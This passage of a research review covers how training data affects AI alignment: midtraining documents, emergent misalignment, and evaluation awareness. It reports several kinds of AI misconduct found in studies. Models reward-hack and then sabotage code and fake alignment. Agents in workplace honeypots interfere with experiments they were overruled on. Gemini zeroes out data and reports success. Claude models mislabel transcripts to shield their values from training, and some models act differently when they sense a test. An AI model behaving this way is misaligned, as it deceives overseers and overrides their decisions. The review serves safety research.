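If the problem comes from expectations about AI characters that a model learns in pretraining, a developer could also try to change those expectations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents before the usual chat training. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution. Others were stories in which an AI behaves well, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations. None was specifically about blackmail or the other honeypots.

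The method used a wide range of documents and closely controlled their content. Claude generated about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote documents for each. Another copy of Claude then revised every document against the constitution, and a final scoring step removed those that were inconsistent with it.

A large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 22%, which was an average over three honeypots and came from a finished model. The models here had received only a small amount of generic chat training after the documents. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team suspects that stories showing emotional balance and healthy boundaries helped, but says any stories about kind, ethical AIs might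 have worked as well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a contrary result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but their average scores on agentic tests did not differ significantly.

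OpenAI's results could differ from Anthropic's because OpenAI used a narrower set of fictional scenarios with no constitution behind them, and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The two studies still partly agree, because on an adapted version of the blackmail test, the copy trained on good examples behaved better than the copy trained on bad ones.

But both copies behaved better on that test than the copy that had seen no such documents. Reading documents about AI misconduct may make a model more alert to it, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. Kutasov and colleagues compared their first set of stories with no stories at all, so some of the stories' benefit could have come from their subject rather than the admirable behavior in them. Documents about AIs that behave badly would have been a useful control.

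The gains also have to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning on harmlessness, and the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead. De la Fuente and Conmy tested a less favorable case, training on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. They used two models that other researchers had trained to follow a written philosophy, one of which had first been trained on documents about it. At the worst point, the model without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement on agentic honeypots, and the model with them had lost 39%. Each model had only one run, but a developer who follows safety training with a long period of training on coding would still have reason to repeat the honeypots afterward.

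### Reward hacking and chat-style safety training

In the experiments so far, the misbehavior seems to have existed before safety training began. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) showed that safety training can have the same blind spot when a developer's own reinforcement learning produces the misbehavior. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail.

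MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic uses. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage code when working as a coding agent.

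Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, so a developer who looked only at chats would have thought the training had worked. More diverse safety training was one of three effective remedies. The others were preventing the reward hacking and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in that setting, so that it does not learn to associate reward hacking with being a bad actor.

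The more diverse safety training may have taught a general rule, or it may only have covered situations that were missing before, as the sketches in CLIP's training data did. Researchers could test this by adding many new kinds of chat but no agentic tasks to the training data, then repeating the agentic tests.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports part of this account. Misalignment rose when models began to hack their rewards, did not rise in runs where they never learned to, and stayed low with inoculation prompts. The study also tested whether documents could provide the same protection. After reading them, a model described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, even under adversarial questioning and in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to hack. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to exploit environments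 that reward cheating.

### New failures after the blackmail test

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence, and the original test has become less informative for everyone. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four recent models from three developers took no harmful action in 48 runs of the published blackmail and espionage scenarios. The paper attributes this to developers now training against the scenarios, which have long been public, and calls for harder, less familiar tests.

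In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such tests and found four kinds of failure in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, managers at an AI company have overruled an agent's objection to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. In another, a startup founder wants help hiding a $35,000 payment from investors. In a third, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result.

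The table gives results for Claude models that Anthropic developed with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. The first three columns of results are counts out of 20 runs. The last column is the share of wrong labels in a separate experiment on grading other models.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered the founder's records | Leaked confidential information | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
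| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 74% |

When Claude models interfered with the experiment, they told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11, in one case by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting a successful run. Several models from other developers altered the founder's records in most runs. The leak counts don't include a subtler failure, in which Opus 4.5 gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped the employee write a public question that exposed the misleading result.

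These cases show that a model can score perfectly on the old honeypots and still fail often in new ones. The rates do not measure how often Claude models misbehave in real use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models. For the same reason, the counts cannot be used to rank models or to judge whether alignment has improved overall. Models may also have behaved differently because they recognized a test.

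Many of the new failures also differ in kind. The blackmailing models put their own goals ahead of ethics, whereas several of these models overrode their instructions because of an ethical objection. Training a model to reason about ethics might both reduce blackmail and encourage this kind of interference. The case studies don't compare otherwise identical models with and without that training, so they can't test this idea, and Gemini's behavior shows that Anthropic's methods are not the only possible cause.

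The grading experiment matters most for people who build training data. Models read transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, then labeled whether Claude had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the prompt included a warning that transcripts with this label would be used as negative examples to train future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls. Its error rate fell to 3% when the warning applied to the "compliant" label instead.

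Models from other developers made far fewer such errors, although the team had chosen transcripts involving values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. A stricter definition of compliance cut Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 86% to 7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 76% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose one.

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to filter, rewrite and score much of their data. If a model doing this work might object to the purpose of the training, a developer could have it label each sample twice, telling it the second time that the labels will be used for the opposite purpose. A person could then review the samples whose labels changed.

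## Narrow training data with broad effects on behavior

Training data does not always have to resemble the situations where a model will act. The advice on ethical dilemmas came entirely from chats without tools, yet training on it improved the behavior of agents. Narrow data can also cause bad behavior in just as wide a range of situations, and researchers studied that case first.

### Insecure code and bad advice

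In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Later work found that training on the educational version can still cause some misbehavior when a question has a similar classroom framing.

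Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and found that training on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, had the same effect. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for ten quick ways to make money, listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced emergent misalignment, even though the model was given no examples of them.

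Good examples in the same dataset did not reliably cancel the effect of the bad ones. In health datasets of 6,000 examples, some misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong, while with code it took three quarters.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, models had learned on average 93% of the insecure coding skill, so stopping early would often have avoided the misalignment. They also note that the original study's best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

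Insecure code seems to be a fairly weak trigger, though. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, bad advice caused more misalignment than bad code, and they cite work by Turner and others in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

### Characters learned in pretraining

In the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining how different characters talk and act, because it has to predict text by many kinds of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. They predict that training on a given answer to a request will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way.

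The idea resembles Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose a pretrained model initially treats a well-meaning programmer as 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one. The malicious programmer would put a security flaw in half of all answers, and the well-meaning one would do so by mistake in 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so after three the two programmers are equally likely. If the user asks for flawed code, both programmers would supply it, so no number of examples changes the odds. The numbers are invented, and neural networks do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation shows why the wording of a request can change what a model learns from the same answer.

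The effect is broad because a malicious programmer would probably also lie and threaten people, so a model that has moved toward this character will behave differently on many subjects.

Evidence from inside the models supports this account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, the one that most influenced misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the team's tests detected any misbehavior.

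In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models with better initial behavior deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so erosion cannot be the whole cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

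### Rewarding good behavior in one field

Narrow examples of good behavior might improve a model broadly, just as a few thousand examples of bad code can make one worse in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. They defined fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated realistic conversations in twelve fields that called for these traits. In one conversation, a user asks whether a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real. The scoring rules reward the assistant for retracting a claim that it can't verify.

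They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were significant.

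In a second experiment, the replacement data came only from health. The model trained on this data improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Conversely, a model trained on conversations that excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

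The two averages come from different sets of evaluations, one of 19 and one of 53, so the larger average does not show that health data worked better than data from twelve fields. An average also depends on how much room for improvement each test leaves, and a few tests like the coding one, where the ordinary model did very badly, can raise it considerably. A fair ranking would require testing both models on the same evaluations.

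The health data was narrow only in topic, since a health conversation can involve honesty, uncertainty, pressure from a user and risk to a third party. The other 95% of the training was the usual varied mixture. The experiment shows that examples of good behavior need not come from every field, but not that a model can do without varied training altogether.

In a control experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original reward had improved results on seven. Training on a wider range of difficult situations was therefore not enough without a reward that distinguished handling them well from ordinary helpfulness.

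Some of the improvement came with more refusals, as the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But refusals do not account for most of the gains, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team compared only cases in which neither model refused. On evaluations built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, much smaller than on the full set.

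Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between different alignment evaluations was only about 0.11. This is more than chance would produce, but too low for a gain on one evaluation to predict much about any other particular one, so good behavior is also far from a single quantity that training can increase.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly compared narrow and broad data in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with Mistral-7B, a small model they had trained to help with any request. They then trained different versions of it, each on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the broad versions, but only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow ones.

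The original model gave harmful responses to more than 90% of the test requests. Every kind of narrow training reduced this rate by at least 56 percentage points and helped even with types of harm that the team had carefully filtered out of the training data. Training on the same number of examples from a broad range of categories made the model safer still. The test favored broad training because it covered much the same categories, but a deployed model will also receive requests of all these kinds, which is a practical reason to train broadly.

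Training on narrow examples changed more than the models' general tendency to refuse. Del Pinal and colleagues had written the responses according to different ethical theories, and models trained on consequentialist refusals of harassment or crime also became more likely to agree with utilitarian statements. The choice of theory affected how well the training transferred. Virtue ethics produced the safest model when the data was broad, but consequentialism did when the data covered only harassment. A developer who compares constitutions only on familiar cases might therefore choose one that transfers less well.

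### Changes of task and changes of topic

How far a behavior spreads depends partly on the task the model was trained on. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned each model on bad answers from one of the twelve combinations, then tested it on all twelve.

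Misbehavior spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one topic usually tutored badly in the others too, but its summaries were less affected. Misbehavior transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do. Tasks differed partly because some leave less room for misbehavior; a summary of a math passage, for example, offers few ways to be harmful but coherent. But the same pattern appeared in an artificial language, where the team could vary topic similarity and task similarity independently.

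The artificial language also let them measure how well a model had learned each task beforehand. Misbehavior spread further across topics when the model already performed the task reliably. The comparison includes only six tasks, but it fits the idea that a model uses the same internal computation for a well-learned task in every topic, so changing that computation in one topic changes it in all of them.

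For refusal training, this suggests that adding a new kind of task may be more useful than adding another topic. For example, a developer whose training data consists of chats about fraud, weapons and stalking might gain more from adding examples of an agent moving money or editing files than from adding chats about a fourth topic. Askin and colleagues did not test agents, so their results are only suggestive here.

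Removing the misalignment took much less data than causing it. Training on good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations brought it close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. Wang and colleagues similarly found that 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the broad misalignment in GPT-4o, and the same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health answers still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Narrow training on another subject can therefore remove the broad misalignment while leaving much of the original bad behavior.

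Misbehavior can even spread through answers that contain none of it. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up the traits of a "teacher" model from apparently harmless outputs. Askin and colleagues trained teachers to misbehave, had them answer ordinary questions, and used another model to filter out misaligned answers. Students based on Llama-3.1-8B that trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned responses 57.6% of the time in tests, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the teachers answered math problems instead, the rate was 25.6%, even though the students trained on over six times as many examples. The teacher determined which tasks and topics the misbehavior affected most, while how much of it the students picked up depended on the data. Developers who use one model to write another's training data therefore have to check that model as well as the data.

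### Learning a skill without the side effects

Developers sometimes want a model to learn from narrow data without changing elsewhere, which researchers call selective generalization. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on questions about greatest common divisors. Some users asked for the answer, while others proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked whether it was right. The model improved at arithmetic but also became more willing to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine.

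Every label in this dataset was correct, but the dataset had no examples in which the assistant should disagree, just as the refusal data had no harmful requests to an agent. Adding examples in which the assistant corrects a user about capital cities did not reliably fix the problem. For questions about divisors, only corrections about divisors worked.

The researchers had more success when they used their extra examples to limit change, instead of training the model to imitate them:

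L = L_task + β · KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

L_task is the ordinary training loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's new distribution of responses to the extra examples has moved from the old one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its previous behavior. With about 300 general examples, this penalty did more than simple mixing to stop the effects of harmful medical training from spreading to other subjects. None of the seven methods tested avoided the trade-off entirely, and stronger protection generally meant the model learned less of the new skill.

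The penalty is useful only if the old behavior was good. It would help a developer who adds coding skills to a well-behaved assistant, but if an assistant already helps with harmful requests whenever it has tools, the penalty would preserve that fault.

### Documents that change what examples teach

If training selects a character, a developer could also influence which one by changing what the model learns about the available characters. One way to do this is midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model is still trained to predict text, but on documents the developer has chosen.

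In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

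They then tested the method on agents. The documents explained a model spec, a written account of the intended behavior, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were simple chats, while the tests were agentic honeypots similar to the blackmail scenario. With both stages of training, the rate of misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on only the documents or only the chats did not come close to these results.

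Explaining the values behind the rules reduced misbehavior, but so did more detailed rules that were as long as the explanations. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In one Qwen model, the rate of this failure was 20% with bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened at an earlier stage, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When about 1% of the training text described AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations, the models chose the misaligned option in 9% of two-option questions, down from 45%. On questions with no corresponding documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the two rates to 31% and 22%.

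OpenAI's midtraining study used documents from this collection and found no significant average difference on agentic tests. On chat tests, the copy trained on good AI behavior had no consistent advantage over the copy trained on bad behavior. The copy trained on bad behavior did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Tests | Effect of good documents |
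|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Stories and articles about AIs choosing well | General fine-tuning and preference training | Two-option questions | Misaligned choices down from 34% to 9% |
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Chats that follow the spec | Agents facing replacement | Large reduction, together with the chats |
| OpenAI | Part of the collection by Tice and colleagues | Reasoning about math and code | Questions, chats and agent tasks | Clear on questions, not on agent tasks |

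The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Tice and colleagues used only two-option questions, because their models were too small for agentic work, and OpenAI also found an effect on such questions. The amount of text is a less likely explanation. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, but Tice and colleagues found that 500 million tokens added at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as ten times as many spread throughout.

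The later training probably matters more. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the behavior the documents explained. OpenAI followed its documents with math and code, which gave the model no examples of ethical behavior to interpret. Training on documents alone nearly failed in the Qwen experiments, which fits this explanation.

### Two percent of conflicting examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can undo what a model learns from documents. In their fictional setting, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a seven-rule charter or by choosing the most profitable crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted,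 the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In ordinary conversation, it described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

These 164 examples are distinguishing cases, and they had far more effect than similar shares did in some of the maze games, where agents needed about 10%. This is possibly because the mouse had to learn how to find the cheese, whereas the language model could already follow either motive and only needed to be shown which one to use. This helps a developer whose rare cases are correct. But if reviewers make the same mistake in one example out of fifty, and only those examples separate two motives, the mistake could decide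 which motive the model learns.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. With supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, a Gemma model trained on documents about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a model that was not. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model could reason first, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the profitable crew. The documents' weaker influence under reinforcement learning may be another reason for OpenAI's result. In the experiments described earlier, documents about Claude's constitution kept their advantage through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, so it reinforced the behavior the documents described.

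### When the pretrained model has the right concept

Training on narrow data seems to generalize well when the pretrained model has already learned the intended concept and the examples or rewards point to it. Honesty is a likely example. Pretraining text describes honest and dishonest doctors, programmers and accountants, so rewarding a model for honesty about a clinical trial can plausibly affect how it reports the results of a coding task.

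An invented rule gives the model much less to build on. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules during fine-tuning and taught the other two only through the documents. The models learned the five demonstrated rules fully. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in the smaller one. These gains shrank when the team removed examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. A company's own rule, such as keeping customer records for seven years, is more like the charter's rules than like honesty, so a developer should expect to demonstrate it in each kind of task where it applies.

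Having the concept is not enough if the training does not single it out. The models rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve, though they saw the same difficult conversations as the models that did and presumably had as good a concept of honesty. Cheese preferences fit two sets of values, and insecure code fits malice better than good intentions. For the same reason, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests in chats can fail to refuse them when acting as an agent, even if it has a clear concept of harm.

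The test suggested earlier would check whether training an agent on fraud also makes it refuse to help with stalking or sabotage. It would be more informative with a second copy of the model, trained on the same number of examples but covering several kinds of harm other than stalking and sabotage. If the fraud-only copy did about as well, it would have learned something more general than a rule about fraud. The test should also include harmless tasks that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a copy that had simply learned to refuse more often would look equally successful.

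## Models that recognize training and test conditions

Suppose the developer fills the gap in the assistant's data by writing several thousand harmful requests and scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. Invented scenarios tend to share features that real work lacks. For example, the company has a made-up name, the incriminating email arrives an hour before the chance to delete it, and every message in the inbox relates to the plot. If the assistant meets serious temptation only in such scenarios, the rule "behave well when this looks like a test" fits the training data as well as the intended rule does.

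This cue is harder to catch than a keyword or a camera angle because the developer's tests usually contain it too. For example, a model might never misbehave when it recognizes a test, but misbehave in 10% of the tempting situations it takes for real. Its measured rate of misbehavior would be 2% if it recognized 80% of the tests and 0.5% if it recognized 95%, although its behavior in real use would be the same.

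Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test or in training. It is harmless unless the model's good behavior depends on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and others, who found that the ability to recognize a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. A model that is good at spotting tests may therefore behave the same way outside them.

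### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained partly on honeypot-like scenarios, often remarked that a situation looked staged. In an automated audit described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, it refused or objected in about 13% of transcripts because the situation looked like a test or a trick. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version spontaneously mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But the model did no better than its predecessors when the institute directly asked it to distinguish tests from real use. Training seems to have made the model more likely to use an ability it already had.

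Anthropic does not fully know why, but it expects the cause is related to its expansion of harmlessness training to cover behaviors similar to some of those in the tests. During training, similar remarks appeared largely in environments about high-stakes decisions by agents. In one, the model wrote that it was being tested on whether it would falsify financial documents to preserve its existence.

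Anthropic also observed that models rarely do anything harmful in runs where they say they are in a test. It notes that Schoen and others saw the same when they stress-tested training against scheming in 2025. This correlation does not show how much of a model's good behavior comes from noticing the test, because a model that reasons carefully might both notice the test and act well. Knecht and others, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

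To investigate the cause, Anthropic's researchers chose 14 directions in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seemed to represent fakery, fiction or testing, suppressed them one at a time, and repeated the tests. The last column of the table shows the result for the direction whose suppression raised misbehavior most.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehavior, Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior, Sonnet 4.5 | Same, with awareness suppressed |
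|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | About 11% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | Over 40% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | – | 0% | 0% |

Suppression could undo roughly three quarters of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the synthetic honeypots, but it undid only a small part on research sabotage, even though the model had identified the scenario as a test every time. The synthetic honeypots were also very similar to scenarios Anthropic had used in training, so the dependence was strongest roughly where we would expect if the model had learned the spurious rule.

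The 8–9% is a worst case, since most of the directions produced rates between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehavior, which makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation. Some damage is still possible, because in one run the altered model deleted incriminating files without any of the deliberation that normally precedes such an act. The measured rates could also be too low, because suppressing one direction may leave other signs of a test intact.

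Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. When its awareness of being tested was suppressed, its failures were mostly cases of going along with harmful instructions, and Anthropic suspects that recognizing a test simply makes ethical principles more salient to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that this awareness was not the main reason for the model's better results, because the model also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use.

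### Training without honeypots

For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the kinds of training data it suspected of making the problem worse. The model's *System Card* (2025) states that Anthropic never trained it on prompts resembling honeypots. Its training instead included requests for advice on ethical dilemmas, like those described earlier.

An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training to a similar level. Anthropic guesses that training the model to think about the motives behind a prompt encouraged it to consider testing as one of them. So a model can talk about tests without being trained on honeypot-like data.

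Suppressing awareness changed behavior less in Opus 4.5. It raised misbehavior slightly on the blackmail test and not at all on research sabotage or on framing someone for a crime. In the broader audit it had a modest effect, but suppressing random features had a similar, weaker effect. Anthropic judges that Opus 4.5's behavior depends noticeably less on recognizing tests, but cautions that it used somewhat different directions and evaluations for the two models. If that judgment is right, removing the staged scenarios did little to reduce how often the model noticed tests, but made its good behavior depend less on noticing them.

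### Measurements in 2026

Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real conversations and coding sessions. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest in its family.

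Models' internal activity also differs between test and deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use this activity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each.

The effect on behavior is less clear. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far only modestly affected its behavior. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate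 of how the choices changed, or even whether they improved. The 43% could include transcripts in which the model added a sentence about suspecting a test as well as ones in which it abandoned a plan to falsify records.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment. It also measures what a model does when told about a test, which may differ from what it does when it works this out for itself.

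A model that believes it is in a simulation can also behave worse, because it may treat that belief as permission for actions that do real damage if the belief is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In a simulation, attacking the systems would have been the assignment.

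### The dispute over broader scenarios

Seth Herd proposed adding high-stakes decisions to safety training. One critic replied that Anthropic had already done this with Sonnet 4.5, and that this had increased the model's evaluation awareness. Another pointed out that examples far from ordinary use look fake, so the model will realize they are tests.

Herd had assumed that Sonnet 4.5 learned about the tests by accident, from similar material in its pretraining data, and conceded that the attempt seemed to have backfired. But Herd was reluctant to stop training for important decisions and rely on generalization from unimportant ones. Herd suggested that the examples of ethical behavior in complex situations may have been too few and too similar in form, and therefore easy to classify as training or evaluation. If so, more examples in more varied contexts should help, though Herd was unsure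 how much.

The published evidence doesn't settle this. The results for Opus 4.5 partly support the critics, because its behavior seemed to depend less on awareness once the staged scenarios were gone. But the model noticed tests about as often without them, which counts against the critics' account of where awareness comes from. Li and colleagues also cite OpenAI's o3, which began to reason about how it was being assessed after reinforcement learning on capabilities alone. As for Herd's suggestion, Kutasov and colleagues tried far more data of the same kind, which lowered misbehavior on the honeypots but didn't improve the broader assessment. That is evidence against relying on quantity alone, but it doesn't show whether variety of form would have worked.

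An experiment to separate the two views would start several copies of one model from the same point. One copy gets no high-stakes scenarios. The others get them in four versions:

| | One template and one writer | Many formats, lengths, writers and settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios | Few, alike | Few, varied |
| 50,000 scenarios | Many, alike | Many, varied |

The decisions, the quality of the responses, and the amount of other training should be the same throughout. The test then needs pairs of new situations that pose the same temptation, one obviously staged and the other as close to real use as possible. The measure to compare is how much misbehavior differs between the two situations in each pair.

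If the critics are right, all four trained copies should have a wider gap than the copy that saw no scenarios, and varying the format should do little to close it. If Herd is right, the gap should be widest for "many, alike" and shrink toward zero for "many, varied". Counting how often the copies mention tests would be a poor substitute for measuring the gap. It could make a good result look bad, because broader training might lead a model to mention tests constantly and still behave the same way when it isn't being tested.

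### Clean examples that teach a model when to misbehave

A developer worried about staged scenarios has reason to be careful about diluting them with a lot of ordinary, realistic work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that bad training examples with little effect on their own can produce a hidden, conditional behavior once a developer adds good examples of the same kind.

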